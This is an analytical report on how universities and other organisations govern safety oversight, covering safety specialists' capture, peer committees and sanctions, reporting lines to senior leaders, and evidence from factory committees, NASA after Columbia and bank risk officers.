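A specialist who spends years in a laboratory may come to see its hazards the way its scientists do. Regulators are "captured" when they serve the industry they oversee instead of the public, and a safety specialist who depends on researchers' goodwill could be captured in a similar way. For example, in a laboratory that treats lab coats as a sign of inexperience, a specialist who wants to fit in may stop reminding people to wear them.

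The radiation staff at Eastern gave some grounds for this worry. After the meeting about moving laboratories, their representative was thanked for being the only one who stuck up for the researchers. Another specialist told Huising that fixing a problem on the spot left no complaint or record, and nobody outside the laboratory knew about it. Discretion makes researchers more willing to talk, but it stops the university from learning from their mistakes. If six laboratories put needles in the wrong bin in the same month, only the radiation staff would know that the training had failed.

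The radiation staff helped researchers mostly with their own labour, moving refrigerators and changing filthy exhaust filters, but they rarely relaxed a rule. They insisted on two days without radioactive work before the move, and they made the researcher sort out the needles. Silbey describes a compromise between doing favours and granting exemptions. Safety staff adapted the details of implementation to different disciplines, and scientists accepted monitoring they might otherwise have resisted.

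Whether safety staff are accommodating researchers or giving in to them depends on what happens to the hazard. Suppose a laboratory keeps propping open a door that needs to stay shut. The first two responses below resemble what the two groups at Eastern did, and a researcher there suggested the third.

| Specialist's response | Likely effect on the door | Complaint to managers? |
|---|---|---|
| Reprimands the group once a year | Shut for a few days | Likely |
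| Sympathizes, insists and keeps coming back | Shut more often while the visits continue | Unlikely |
| Has a self-closing door fitted | Shut, unless someone wedges it | Unlikely |
| Stops mentioning it | Open | Unlikely |

A manager cannot tell the last three responses apart by counting complaints, although only the fourth abandons the precaution. Somebody has to look at the door, preferably someone who does not know the group, because familiarity can make people lenient. This seems to have happened when Minnesota's safety officers scored their own laboratories.

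The manager can also ask the specialist to explain each exception in writing. If an exception is sensible, the specialist should be able to name the precaution that replaces the rule, such as a self-closing door. A specialist who can only say that the group is careful has probably stopped objecting. Another useful question is when the specialist last refused something a researcher wanted. A long time without a refusal may only mean that the laboratory is well run, but it is a good reason to send a second inspector.

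Keeping specialists attached to their own profession may also help. For *Warriors versus experts* (2016), DiBenigno spent 30 months studying conflict between US Army commanders, who wanted units ready for missions, and mental health providers, who were more concerned with individual soldiers. According to the Yale Daily News, the conflict persisted where providers had no assigned commanders, but the two sides cooperated better where each provider served particular commanders while remaining based in a mental health clinic. DiBenigno told MIT Sloan that this arrangement, which she calls "anchored personalization", helps groups align their goals without one side adopting the other's point of view.

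Eastern's radiation staff had a similar arrangement, since they worked in the laboratories but belonged to a group of fellow specialists. The Army research makes it plausible that belonging to this group protected them from capture, but Huising did not compare them with specialists who had no such group.

### Did regular visits prevent accidents?

These studies measured complaints and compliance, not injuries. Huising tracked which complaints reached managers and how much control the specialists kept. Huising and Silbey followed more than 30 questions about compliance, and the EPA judged the management system, not the number of accidents. Evans and Silbey recorded which precautions people took but did not calculate an accident rate.

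The only comparison of accidents shows no benefit from regular visits. The two groups at Eastern had worked in their different ways for more than twenty years before the management system arrived, and Huising reports no difference in recorded accidents, failures or problems over that time. Regular visits may have had no effect, or an effect could have gone undetected because serious accidents are rare and the records were probably poor. Eastern had no record of any spill, even though Huising watched radiation staff clean up minor ones.

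A university could test this by measuring contamination instead of waiting for injuries. The radiation staff already took wipe samples from floors and sinks and tested them. A safety office could choose laboratories at random for fortnightly visits, leave the others with annual inspections, and send outsiders to take the same samples, unannounced, in both groups.

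## Department safety committees and sanctions by peers

A safety specialist who cannot persuade a professor has to take the problem to somebody with more authority, which at many universities is a committee consisting mostly of other professors. Some of these committees can close a laboratory, while others only discuss accident reports.

### What a committee can do

An advisory committee reviews hazards and recommends changes, but somebody else decides whether to make them. Under Tennessee Tech's *Lab Safety Charter Procedures* (2026), for example, the university's laboratory safety committee can recommend that officials discipline a person who breaks the rules.

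Other committees must approve research before it starts. Federal rules for publicly funded research require a biosafety committee for work with recombinant DNA and an animal care committee for work with vertebrates. A laboratory has to wait for their approval, whereas one that fails an inspection usually keeps working until somebody stops it. The committees can also report violations to outside bodies. Tennessee Tech's *IBC Charter Procedures* (2026) directs the biosafety committee to report serious ones to the National Institutes of Health, a major funder of research.

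A few committees can punish people. At Eastern, a university-wide safety committee, which got its authority from the president, had the final say over discipline.

The president of Tennessee Tech appoints the members of both its committees for renewable three-year terms. Federal rules require a biosafety committee to have at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, and an animal care committee to include a veterinarian, an outsider and someone who is not a scientist. Members of these committees, which approve research, may not help review their own projects, except to answer questions. Committees that deal with ordinary laboratory hazards may have looser rules. The University of Michigan tells its safety committees to assess concerns without bias, but its resolution policy has no rule for what members should do when a concern is about their own laboratory.

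### Why a professor might listen to other professors

A chemist can dismiss a safety officer for not understanding chemistry, but can less easily dismiss another chemist that way. Scientists on a committee can also tell a sound objection, such as the one about acids bursting sealed jars, from an excuse. A PI may care more about colleagues' respect than about an inspection report. In the ACS Division of Chemical Health and Safety's *Constructing Consequences for non-compliance*, a discussion among safety practitioners and researchers, one participant said universities have little leverage over professors unless they hire for safety, reward it, or have professors who demand it of one another.

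However, colleagues also have reasons to be lenient. They vote on one another's promotions, they share equipment, and their own laboratories will be inspected too, so a professor who votes to close a colleague's laboratory may later need that colleague's support. Professors may accept their peers' judgement partly because their peers seldom rule against them.

### Eastern's catalogue of consequences

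Eastern's consent decree required the university to describe the possible consequences for people who did not follow its safety procedures. Huising and Silbey took notes at the meetings where professors, laboratory managers, safety staff and university lawyers argued over what those consequences should be. The table summarizes the list they eventually adopted.

| Severity | Definition | Possible consequences |
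|---|---|---|
| Minor | Unintentional and isolated, with no harm or immediate risk | A discussion, an oral warning, help from the coordinator, retraining |
| Moderately serious | Unintentional, but repeated to a limited extent or posing a moderate immediate risk | An oral or written warning, peer review, a written plan, suspension of the activity until the plan is ready or complete |
| Very serious | Persistently repeated, or a single incident that is intentional, does significant harm or poses a significant immediate risk | Appearing before the university-wide committee, limits on buying or using hazardous materials, loss of research funds, closure of the laboratory, dismissal |

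These sanctions are severe enough to worry any PI. But the department's safety committee decides how serious an incident is, so the PI's own colleagues largely determine whether the harshest ones are possible.

A facilities coordinator described how a complaint would move up through the department. The laboratory's safety representative first tells the PI, who says "don't bother me". The representative then brings in the department's coordinator, and if the PI rebuffs them both, they go to the department head. If the PI rebuffs the head too, the matter goes to the department committee, which the coordinator called "all powerful". Huising and Silbey thought this was ironic, because the committee consists of professors who don't want to be bothered either.

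### How the text changed between drafts

The first version, written in the first year of the decree, had one page on responsibilities and two on consequences. The final version had twelve pages. The definitions of the three severity levels hardly changed, except that "event" became "incident".

Much of the new text gave the people applying the catalogue more room for judgement. The drafters added principles, which grew from five to eight and moved to the front of the document. Under one, no incident carried a "mandatory sentence". Under another, consequences need not be punitive and could reward good performance. The drafters also expected each department to develop its own "common law" about which incidents were minor and which were serious, and EHS staff to encourage departments to treat similar cases alike.

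Under a clause added late, committees were to consider how far the problem was under the person's control rather than the university's. Many recurring faults involved broken fume hoods or eyewash stations, which only the university's slow facilities office could repair, and it would be unfair to punish a PI who had reported a broken hood and was still waiting. But a PI who never reported it can also use the clause to contest a sanction.

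The drafters also disagreed about keeping records. People from the laboratories wanted no written record of minor lapses. One drafter objected that a person could then receive five oral warnings from five people for the same fault, and nobody would know it was a repeat offence. Under the final text, a minor incident leads first to a discussion, which may become an oral warning. Nobody writes this down unless it happens during an official inspection. This weakens the rest of the catalogue, because a committee cannot easily show that a fault is "persistently repeated" if nobody recorded the earlier occasions.

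The professors and laboratory staff wanted to control the wording. The university's lead attorney edited their finished draft, and although most of the changes were grammatical, members were so offended that they stopped taking part for a long time. They asked for complete minutes and recorded votes before they would continue.

### Did the catalogue shield professors?

Huising and Silbey concluded that Eastern had built a system that protected professors from responsibility and its consequences, but they did not conclude that its laboratories were unsafe. Coordinators, safety representatives and specialists who worked around uncooperative PIs noticed problems and got them fixed. They were the main reason standards stayed high, although they had no formal responsibility for meeting those standards.

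The head of radiation protection could remember only three cases reaching the top level of the university in more than 25 years. In one, a scientist had deliberately broken the rules and admitted it in an email, and the president recommended dismissal. So the university could punish a scientist severely when the proof was clear. There may have been few cases because serious violations were rare or earlier steps resolved them, but colleagues may also have let cases drop.

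Those cases came before the new catalogue was finished, so they do not test it. Huising and Silbey mainly studied how people wrote the rules, not how department committees later applied them. A committee with wide discretion can be strict as well as lenient. The study shows that professors secured rules under which they could often excuse one another, but it gives less evidence of how often they did so.

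A chemistry professor at the meetings raised the separate objection that a committee takes too long to assemble when a danger needs immediate attention. Committees are better suited to persistent problems, and someone else needs the power to stop an experiment that may be about to explode.

### Michigan's committees recommend and executives decide

The University of Michigan has 15 local safety committees, most of them for a single school or college. According to the university's *About the Research Safety First Initiative and Safety Committees*, a professor usually chairs each committee, and the dean's "safety accountability lead" handles problems the committee cannot solve. When somebody raises a concern, the committee gathers information from everyone involved, discusses the concern at a full meeting and votes on a solution.

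If that fails, the matter can go to the university-wide Research and Academic Safety Committee. According to the University of Michigan's *Research and Academic Safety Committee Charge* (2015), three senior executives give the committee its mandate, and its regular voting members are mainly professors with no role on a local committee. This rule keeps a professor from judging the same case at both levels. The committee investigates, votes on a recommendation and tries to finish within 60 days, but the university's executives make the final decision.

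Short of closing a laboratory, the executives can order more monitoring, restrict the chemicals a group uses, limit its working hours or stop it from hiring students. These sanctions may be more credible than a threat of closure, because a ban on hiring students, for example, would hurt a PI without ending everyone else's research.

The university-wide committee also sends a letter to the department chair, the accountability lead and the local committee's chair when one inspection finds three or more repeated faults. The University of Michigan compares each inspection only with the previous one, so a fault that disappears for one inspection and then returns does not count as a repeat. But untidiness in two places counts as two repeats if the previous inspection found it too.

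Peers hold most of the votes on the university-wide committee, whose roster lists eight voting members: six professors, the head of EHS and the director of a centre for student projects. The university says that the chair of a local committee and the accountability lead should ideally be different people, but one person does both jobs in four of the 15 units: architecture, art and design, the library and the unit for laboratory animal medicine. In those units, a committee that needs help with a stubborn PI has to appeal to its own chair. Engineering, medicine and the main college of arts and sciences keep the two jobs separate.

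### Ohio State's route to a lockout

Ohio State University's *Biohazard Violation* sets out a process in which safety professionals and committee chairs act together:

1. The department chair learns of a possible violation. If it is significant or repeated, or has led to injury or exposure, the university's research-compliance office convenes a group that includes the department chair, biosafety officers and the chairs of the relevant research committees. The department chair may investigate alone but must report within a week, or within 24 hours in an emergency.
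2. If this does not resolve the matter, the compliance office investigates with the biosafety officers and committee chairs.
3. The compliance office, the university's biosafety officer and the committee chairs agree on a memo that tells the PI what to correct.
4. If the PI does not fully comply, the biosafety officer issues a stop-work order in cooperation with the compliance office and the committee chairs. The university may also consider withdrawing the PI's research funds and may lock the PI out of the laboratory.
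5. The PI can appeal to the relevant committees. The vice president for research then decides whether they acted appropriately.
6. A PI who loses can appeal to the university's biosafety coordinating committee, which asks recognized experts for their opinions. The vice president for research makes the final decision.

Scientists who chair research committees take part in both the memo and the order, so the biosafety officer doesn't have to confront the PI alone. A PI will find it hard to dismiss all of them as bureaucrats. The policy also requires immediate action when someone could get hurt, so a dangerous experiment doesn't have to continue during the early steps.

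The appeals are less independent. The committee chairs help decide on the stop-work order, and their committees then hear the first appeal. The second appeal brings in new experts, but the executive responsible for the university's research still decides the outcome.

### British factories

Most research on whether safety committees prevent injuries comes from factories, where workers and managers serve on them together. These committees mainly discuss hazards and follow up on repairs, so the studies test whether a standing committee makes a workplace safer, but not whether professors will discipline one another.

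The most influential study is Reilly, Paci and Holl's *Unions, Safety Committees and Workplace Injuries* (1995). It used a 1990 government survey of 432 private manufacturing plants to compare seven ways of consulting workers with leaving safety entirely to managers. Plants where managers decided alone had an estimated 10.6 injuries per 1,000 employees. Plants where unions chose all the workers on a dedicated safety committee had 5.7 fewer, a drop of more than half, and plants whose committees had no union appointees had 4.9 fewer. British safety regulators quoted the result for union-chosen committees in policy documents, and the national trade union federation, the TUC, cites the study in *The Union Effect*.

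Nichols, Walters and Tasiran (2004), in *The Relation between Arrangements for Health and Safety and Injury Rates*, tried to reproduce the result. They could not reconstruct the original sample exactly but came close, with 436 plants. They also analysed a later survey, from 1998, which counted a wider range of injuries. The table shows estimated injuries per 1,000 employees.

| Analysis | Managers alone | With consultation | Statistically significant? |
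|---|---|---|---|
| Reilly and colleagues, 1990 data, all-union committees | 10.6 | 4.9 | Yes |
| Replication, 1990 data, all-union committees | 5.1 | 4.5 | No |
| Simplified model, 1990 data, any form of consultation | 3.4 | 2.9 | Narrowly missed |
| Simplified model, 1998 data, any form of consultation | 16.3 | 15.6 | No |
| 1998 data, corrected for which plants consult workers | 36 | 26 | Yes |

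The original model had 42 variables for 432 plants, or about ten plants per variable. Some categories had only a few plants, so small differences in the sample could change the estimates greatly. Nichols and colleagues concluded that safety should not be left to managers alone, but that they could not tell from the data which kind of committee works best. Even the first conclusion is uncertain, since only one of their two simplified models came close to statistical significance.

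Other analyses of the 1998 survey also produced conflicting results. One team found fewer injuries with one kind of committee and more with two others. Another team found more reported injuries and illnesses where workers had formal representation. Workers with someone to turn to may report injuries that others keep quiet about, so this finding need not mean that representation is harmful.

### Dangerous workplaces may be more likely to have committees

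These comparisons suffer from selection bias, which arises when workplaces with committees already differ from the rest. Suppose a committee prevents one injury a year per 100 workers, but only the more dangerous factories set one up. If those factories would otherwise have seven injuries and the safer ones have five, the factories with committees will still have six, and committees will seem to make work more dangerous. The bias can also make a useless committee look effective, if careful managers set one up at the same time as they buy safer machines.

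Litwin (2000), in *Trade Unions and Industrial Injury in Great Britain*, found evidence of the first pattern. Unions tended to be present in accident-prone workplaces and then reduced injuries there. Nichols and colleagues tried to correct for this in the last row of the table. They used average pay to help predict which plants would consult workers, then related injuries to the prediction rather than to each plant's actual practice. This works only if pay has no other connection with injuries, which is doubtful because dangerous jobs may pay more and skilled jobs may be safer. Both corrected rates are also far above the 16 injuries per 1,000 that the survey recorded across manufacturing.

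Laws that make committees compulsory reduce selection bias, because employers no longer choose whether to have one. A 2001 comparison of American states by Smitha and colleagues found that compulsory committees had a larger effect on injury rates than any other state policy examined. But states that pass such laws may also differ from other states in ways that affect injury rates.

### Pennsylvania's discount

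Since 1994, Pennsylvania has given employers 5 percent off their workers' compensation insurance if they have a certified committee of workers and managers. Liu, Burns and colleagues (2010), in *The Pennsylvania Certified Safety Committee Program*, found that larger firms, firms in risky industries and firms with more injuries were more likely to join. A simple comparison would therefore have been misleading, so they compared participants with non-participants that had a similar estimated probability of joining.

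Injury rates fell no more among participants than among the others, but state audits showed that many participants did not meet the programme's requirements. Injuries fell more at firms that complied well than at firms that complied poorly, and they fell at firms that trained their committee members. In an earlier version of the study, Liu and colleagues (2008) thought it likely that the programme prevents injuries when firms carry it out, but that too few did so to produce an overall effect.

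That explanation is reasonable, but the audits do not prove it. A firm that trains its committee and prepares agendas is probably well managed in other ways, and better management could account for the fall in injuries. Comparing changes over time does not rule this out, because a new manager might improve both the committee and the machinery.

More recent insurance figures are no more encouraging. The Pennsylvania Compensation Rating Bureau's *Certified Safety Committee Program 2025 Analysis of Experience* (2026), which covers 2006 to 2022, found that participants would have needed a 2 percent surcharge instead of a 5 percent discount for their claims to match other employers' in proportion to premiums. Premiums already reflect employers' past claims, but the analysis does not otherwise adjust for differences between employers that join and those that don't. Participants are much larger,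 paying an average premium of $94,500, compared with $11,100 for all eligible employers.

### Committees that exist only on paper

An employer can earn a discount or satisfy a law with a committee that does almost nothing. *Uneven Protection at Work During COVID-19* (2026), a study of Ontario, describes earlier research in which some committees existed only on paper and workers did not know who represented them. Grouping such committees with effective ones can hide the benefit of the effective ones.

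Suppose two groups of 100,000 workers would each have 5,000 injuries a year without committees. One group's employers set up committees, and a working committee prevents 10 percent of injuries. The table shows how the difference between the groups shrinks when some committees do nothing. The last column is this difference divided by its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. Researchers usually look for a ratio of about two.

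| Share of workers covered by a working committee | Injuries in the group with committees | Injuries prevented | Difference divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4,500 | 500 | 5.1 |
| 50% | 4,750 | 250 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 4,900 | 100 | 1.0 |

In the last case, a study would probably find no effect, even though the working committees prevented 100 injuries. A study would also find no effect if committees never worked. To tell these cases apart, researchers need to know what the committees do.

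Annalee Yassi and colleagues (2013) reviewed 31 studies to find what makes a committee effective, as described in the University of British Columbia's *Joint Occupational Health and Safety Committee Systematic Review*. They found that adequate information and education were among the factors that mattered. Theirs was a "realist" review, which examines what works in which circumstances and does not calculate an average effect, so it offers advice on running a committee but does not estimate how many injuries one prevents.

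Connecticut law requires safety committees at all but the smallest employers. For *Characteristics of Effective Health and Safety Committees* (2013), Morse, Bracker and colleagues surveyed 380 committee members at 176 factories there, about a third of those they approached. The average committee had almost nine members, who together spent about 1,170 hours a year on its work, at a cost of roughly $40,500.

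Factories that corrected problems faster had lower injury rates. This may be because prompt repairs prevent injuries, or because safer factories have fewer problems to fix. Factories whose committees had more hourly workers also tended to have lower injury rates, but the correlation was weak (−0.09) and accounts for less than 1 percent of the variation between factories. Unlike Liu and colleagues, Morse and colleagues found no link between committee members' training and injuries.

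The Connecticut survey also found that injury rates were higher where managers and hourly workers disagreed more about how safe the factory was. Almost 90 percent of the committees' chairs were managers or supervisors. Professors who run a university committee may likewise think their laboratories are safer than the people who work in them do. Michigan says its university-wide committee includes students and trainees, but the published roster lists none.

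## Reporting lines to senior leadership

Michigan's safety committees can recommend sanctions, but only senior executives can close a laboratory when its school or college has failed to fix the problems there. Whether a safety officer can get those executives to act depends partly on the reporting line, the chain of superiors who hear the officer's concerns and set their budget, pay and promotion. After serious accidents, investigators have repeatedly recommended that safety staff report to more senior leaders.

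### What a reporting line can provide

A line on an organization chart can give safety staff four different things:

- information: a way to tell a senior leader about a hazard without going through the people responsible for it
- budget: money that the people under inspection cannot cut
- career protection: pay and promotion that do not depend on those people
- dispute settlement: the final say in a disagreement, or access to an arbiter who does not answer for the research

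An organization can grant one of these without the rest. The Campbell Institute's *Considerations for Designing an Optimal EHS Organizational Structure* (2024) reports that some companies felt their safety budgets were better protected under human resources, but a human-resources director seldom decides how a plant runs. A tenured professor who chairs an advisory committee has a secure career but can only make recommendations. Michigan's head of EHS settles disputes over stopped work, but that authority does not by itself protect the office's budget. An officer who is allowed to call the president at any time might never do so if a dean sets the officer's salary.

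### The organization chart at Texas Tech

On 7 January 2010 an explosive compound detonated in a chemistry laboratory at Texas Tech University and severely injured a graduate student. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) investigated the university's management as well as the experiment. According to the CSB's *Texas Tech University Case Study*, inspectors had frequently found violations in the 118 chemistry laboratories and reported them to the principal investigator and the department chair, but often nobody corrected them.

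The safety office belonged to facilities, and its line of command led to the vice president for administration and finance. Professors answered to the provost, the university's chief academic officer, through the deans and chairs, and the vice president for research controlled research policy and internal research funds. Nobody expected the safety office to send its findings to either of them. The safety office could not close a laboratory and regarded itself as a "consultant". The chair received the findings but was also a PI, and so had to enforce the rules on their own group.

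After the explosion, Texas Tech made its safety director report directly to the vice president for research. This gave the safety office a superior who could influence professors, but having this arrangement earlier might not have prevented the explosion. A student in the same research groups had previously confused two units of measurement and made 30 grams of an explosive. The PI immediately divided it into less dangerous amounts, and nobody outside the groups heard about the mistake. Because the safety office didn't know about this near miss, it could not have passed it on, even if its director had reported to the president.

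### Facilities, research or the provost

Universities still differ in where they put safety staff. The University of Illinois' *Safety & Compliance* (2025), an organization chart, places occupational safety and environmental compliance under the head of facilities. Stanford University's *EHS Org Chart 2025* (2025) shows an associate vice provost heading the safety office. The University of Michigan shares oversight of its research-safety programme among several executives, including the provost, the chief financial officer and the vice president for research.

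The first two columns of the table follow the CSB's account of Texas Tech, and the other two are inferences from the duties of each post.

| Safety office reports to | Superior's power over a PI | Likely advantage | Likely conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilities or administration | Little | Can get broken equipment repaired | Safety competes with maintenance for money |
| Vice president for research | Research policy and internal funds | Can make safety a condition of support | The same executive wants research to go ahead |
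| Provost or president | Authority over professors, through deans and chairs | Can overrule a department | Has many other duties and wants to keep successful professors |

Having safety staff report to facilities makes more sense than the Texas Tech case might suggest. At Eastern, many recurring faults were in fume hoods and eyewash stations that only the facilities office could repair. But a facilities director can do little about a professor who refuses to make students wear lab coats.

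Moving the safety office under the vice president for research reverses the problem. The vice president can put pressure on professors but also answers for the university's research, and so may be embarrassed by a long closure that he or she has to approve. A university could reduce this conflict by having the research office receive hazard reports and enforce corrections, while the provost or president sets the safety budget and decides appeals.

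### What the national reports recommended

The National Research Council's *Safe Science* (2014), a study of academic chemistry laboratories, is the best-known source for placing the safety office under research, but it supports the idea only modestly. It lists the arrangement among actions for vice presidents and deans, as "an example" of a structure that may integrate safety better into research management. That list is separate from the report's nine numbered recommendations, none of which specifies where the safety office should report.

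The National Research Council recommended that provosts, together with the faculty, make safety culture a criterion for professors' promotion, tenure and pay. An inspection report would then matter to an untenured PI's career no matter whom the inspector reported to. It would matter less to a tenured full professor, who has fewer promotions left to seek.

Two years later, a task force of the Association of Public and Land-grant Universities (APLU) issued 20 recommendations in *A Guide to Implementing a Safety Culture in Our Universities* (2016). The ninth was to put responsibility for academic safety policy under "one administrative pillar" that includes professors, safety officers and administrators. This would make it harder for each office to assume that another was dealing with a problem, but the recommendation leaves open which pillar to choose.

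The supporting material in APLU's *Recommendations* tends to favour having safety staff report through the research office. It cites the change at Texas Tech and says that the National Research Council "recommended" reporting through research management, which is stronger than the Council's original wording. According to APLU's *About the Task Force on Laboratory Safety*, two university heads of research co-chaired the task force, which may have made the research office seem the natural place for safety staff. Neither report offers evidence that laboratories became safer when a safety office moved.

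### Syracuse's escalation steps

A university can also send information upwards without moving the safety office. Under Syracuse University's *Interim Research Laboratory Safety and Accountability Policy* (April 2025), senior leaders hear about a serious incident by two routes. The PI tells the department chair and the school's associate dean for research, and from them the news reaches the dean and then the provost. The campus police tell EHS, which informs the vice presidents for facilities and research. Both routes lead to the provost, who tells the chancellor jointly with the chief financial officer. So once somebody has called the police, a PI cannot block the news by keeping quiet. The policy also covers near misses that could have caused more than trivial injury or damage, which would have included the 30 grams of explosive at Texas Tech.

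EHS assigns the laboratory one of four levels based on inspection findings, and the level determines who is told about the problem and what happens to the work.

| Level | Typical trigger | Leaders whom EHS informs | Effect on research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An ordinary fault | None; only the PI | Continues; the PI has 30 days to correct the fault |
| 2 | Several unsafe conditions, a repeated fault, or a level 1 fault left for 30 days | Associate dean and chair | Continues under a 30-day plan |
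| 3 | A condition that could quickly become critical, or a level 2 fault left for 30 days | Vice president for research, associate dean and chair | They suspend some or all of it and restrict students' access |
| 4 | An immediate hazard or a serious breach of the law or university policy | Vice president for research, associate dean and chair | They suspend the activity and may change the locks |

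If a PI ignores a fault from the start, it can lead to a suspension after about 60 days. On Michigan's timetable, the fault would only just have reached the university-wide committee by then.

EHS can close a laboratory by itself only if there is an immediate threat to life and property. It can start the escalation process at any level, so it does not have to wait 60 days to act on a dangerous condition. But for an ordinary fault, the associate dean, whose job is to promote the school's research, decides whether the PI has done enough to avoid moving from level 2 to level 3, the final step before a suspension.

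The rules for reopening a suspended laboratory are stricter. EHS inspects again and reports to the vice president, the associate dean, the chair and any relevant safety committee, all of whom must agree that the PI has corrected the problem. A sympathetic chair therefore cannot reopen the laboratory alone. The policy names no one to settle disagreements among them.

### Do outcomes differ between placements?

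No published study appears to compare injuries, violations or repair times at universities that place their safety offices in different parts of the administration. Texas Tech University can be compared before and after its safety office moved to the research office, but it made other changes at the same time. The *TTU Action Plan in Response to U.S. Chemical Safety Board Recommendations* also lists a new chemical safety committee and additional laboratory inspectors. If the university's laboratories became safer, the extra inspectors could be the reason.

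Evidence from companies consists mainly of opinions. The Campbell Institute, part of the US National Safety Council, surveyed 22 safety professionals, mostly at companies with more than 10,000 employees. Companies preferred a direct line to the chief executive, but only 14 percent had one, and at another 55 percent the safety function reported one level lower. In all, 58 percent saw a direct relationship between the structure of the safety function and its success, while 54 percent thought there were no general best practices for designing it. Most companies were satisfied with whatever structure they had. Senior safety staff also have an interest in reporting to the chief executive.

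Many universities have reorganized their administrations, so a better study should be possible. Researchers could compare universities that moved their safety offices with similar ones that had not yet done so. They could measure how long serious findings stayed uncorrected, since accidents are too rare at a single university to be a useful measure.

### NASA's safety offices and the programmes they checked

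NASA, the US space agency, had a senior safety representative, but its safety offices had no independent funding. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of foam had come off the fuel tank during launch and damaged a wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's culture and structure had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

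After a fire killed three astronauts in 1967, Congress made NASA set up separate safety offices, but these still depended on the programmes they oversaw for funding. After the shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, a presidential commission recommended a head of safety who would report directly to NASA's administrator, have direct authority across the agency and be independent of its programmes. NASA created the post that July but did not give it direct authority, and safety work around the agency still depended on other programmes for money.

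In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that safety offices at NASA's field centres got most of their funds from the activities they were supposed to check. It recommended central funding, which NASA did not adopt. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation found that NASA still had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission. It proposed giving such a function one of three "keys" needed to certify a launch, with NASA and its main contractor holding the other two.

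NASA officials told the Board that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem, but the Board found that this was not true in practice. The shuttle programme decided for itself how much safety oversight it needed, and safety staff often accepted serious risks without adequate analysis. Careers in safety had also lost prestige.

Engineers also had poor access to decision-makers during Columbia's last flight. A team assessing the foam strike wanted pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but programme leaders had decided they did not need any. The team had capable leaders and the right expertise, but little direct connection to the managers running the mission. The Board considered this weak connection the main reason communication about the debris was so poor.

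Independence makes it easier for safety staff to voice doubts, but independent funding might not have been enough to save Columbia's crew. Foam had struck shuttles for 22 years, and managers had come to regard it as a maintenance problem. Safety staff with their own budget could have shared that belief, much as the Deepwater Horizon crew accepted a mistaken explanation for their test results.

### An independent technical authority

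The Board recommended an independent technical authority in addition to a stronger safety office. This body of engineers outside the shuttle programme would set the technical requirements and control all waivers (permissions to depart from those requirements). Warwick, reporting for FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte: "The programme should not be deciding its own margins."

A technical authority outside the programme shifts the burden of persuasion from safety staff to the programme manager. Suppose the requirements forbid any debris from hitting the shuttle, but foam hits it on every flight. Under NASA's old arrangement, a worried safety officer had to convince the programme manager to stop flying. With a technical authority, the manager has to convince the authority's engineers to grant a waiver, and the shuttle does not fly until they do. The Columbia Accident Investigation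 Board also asked NASA for a detailed plan before flights resumed and for annual progress reports to Congress.

The Board took its models from organizations with good safety records. The US Navy's nuclear-propulsion programme had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves at least eight years, which gives the director some career protection. In the Navy's programme to keep submarines from flooding, a manager who wants to relax a requirement needs approval from both the organization responsible for the requirement and the one that checks compliance.

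The Board's third model was the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organization that checks rockets for the US Air Force before launch. About 2.9 percent of the launches it helped verify failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. The Board credited the checks with reducing engineering errors, but the two groups may also have differed in rockets, budgets and experience. The Board also picked successful organizations, so its comparison cannot show how many others had an independent authority and still suffered accidents.

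BTW Media recounts that NASA created an independent engineering capacity and resumed flights in July 2005. An outside task group judged that the agency had met the intent of 12 of the 15 recommendations it was supposed to fulfil before flying again. The new arrangements did not eliminate the foam hazard. On the first flight, a large piece came off another part of the tank, and NASA paused flights again to redesign it.

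### Risk officers in banks

Statistics on banks are better than those on laboratories, because bank losses are frequent and public. A bank's risk managers have a problem similar to that of a university's safety staff, because they must restrain traders and executives who earn bonuses by taking risks. If the risk managers lack power, the bank may have appointed them only to satisfy its regulators.

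Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 large American bank holding companies that together held 78 percent of the banking system's assets. For each year from 1994 to 2009, they built an index of the strength and independence of each company's risk management, based on whether it had an officer in charge of risk across the whole business, how important that officer was, and how well the board oversaw risk. The index therefore measures the general standing of risk management, not just its reporting line.

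The main outcome was "tail risk", the average loss on the company's shares on the worst 5 percent of trading days in a year, which is 12 or 13 days out of about 250. A tail risk of 4 percent means the shares fell by an average of 4 percent on those days.

Companies with a higher index in 2005 and 2006 had lower tail risk, fewer bad loans and higher profits and share returns during the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. From 1995 to 2010, companies with a higher index in one year tended to have lower tail risk and a higher return on assets in the next. The index was not linked to annual share returns outside the crisis, so shareholders may have had little reason to reward careful banks before a crisis.

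These outcomes are all financial, and a bank can lose money for reasons that no risk officer controls. A broad index also cannot show whether a risk officer should report to the board or to the chief executive.

### Why cautious banks may have both strong risk officers and low risk

A cautious board may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans. As with factory safety committees, this selection bias could make a useless officer look effective. Suppose ten cautious banks lose 3 percent on their worst days and ten aggressive banks lose 5 percent. Eight of the cautious banks and two of the aggressive ones have a strong risk officer, and the officers have no effect.

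| Banks | Cautious | Aggressive | Average loss on worst days |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a strong risk officer | 8 | 2 | 3.4% |
| Without one | 2 | 8 | 4.6% |

Strong officers would seem to reduce losses by 1.2 percentage points, although the whole difference comes from the banks' attitudes.

Conversely, a bank that plans to take large risks may hire a strong risk officer to control them, which would make such officers look less effective than they are. Ellul and Yerramilli found some sign of this, since companies with larger derivatives-trading operations scored higher on the index.

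They tested the two explanations with the Russian financial crisis of 1998. If banks strengthened their controls in response to danger, those with the highest tail risk that year should have strengthened them most afterwards. They did not, and their index remained lower than other companies' from 1999 to 2009. This suggests that some banks have a lasting appetite for risk that also keeps their risk officers weak.

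Ellul and Yerramilli dealt with lasting differences by comparing each company with itself over time. In the example above, this would remove the false benefit, because no bank changes its attitude. The comparison does not help if a scare leads a bank to promote its risk officer and sell its riskiest assets in the same year. Further statistical tests suggested that such changes of attitude could not explain the whole result, but Ellul and Yerramilli acknowledge that the two explanations are very hard to separate.

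A university that wants to learn from the banks faces the same difficulty. A university may move its safety office under the provost because a new president cares about safety, and that president may also replace old fume hoods and refuse to excuse star professors. Another university that copies only the reporting line could see much less improvement.

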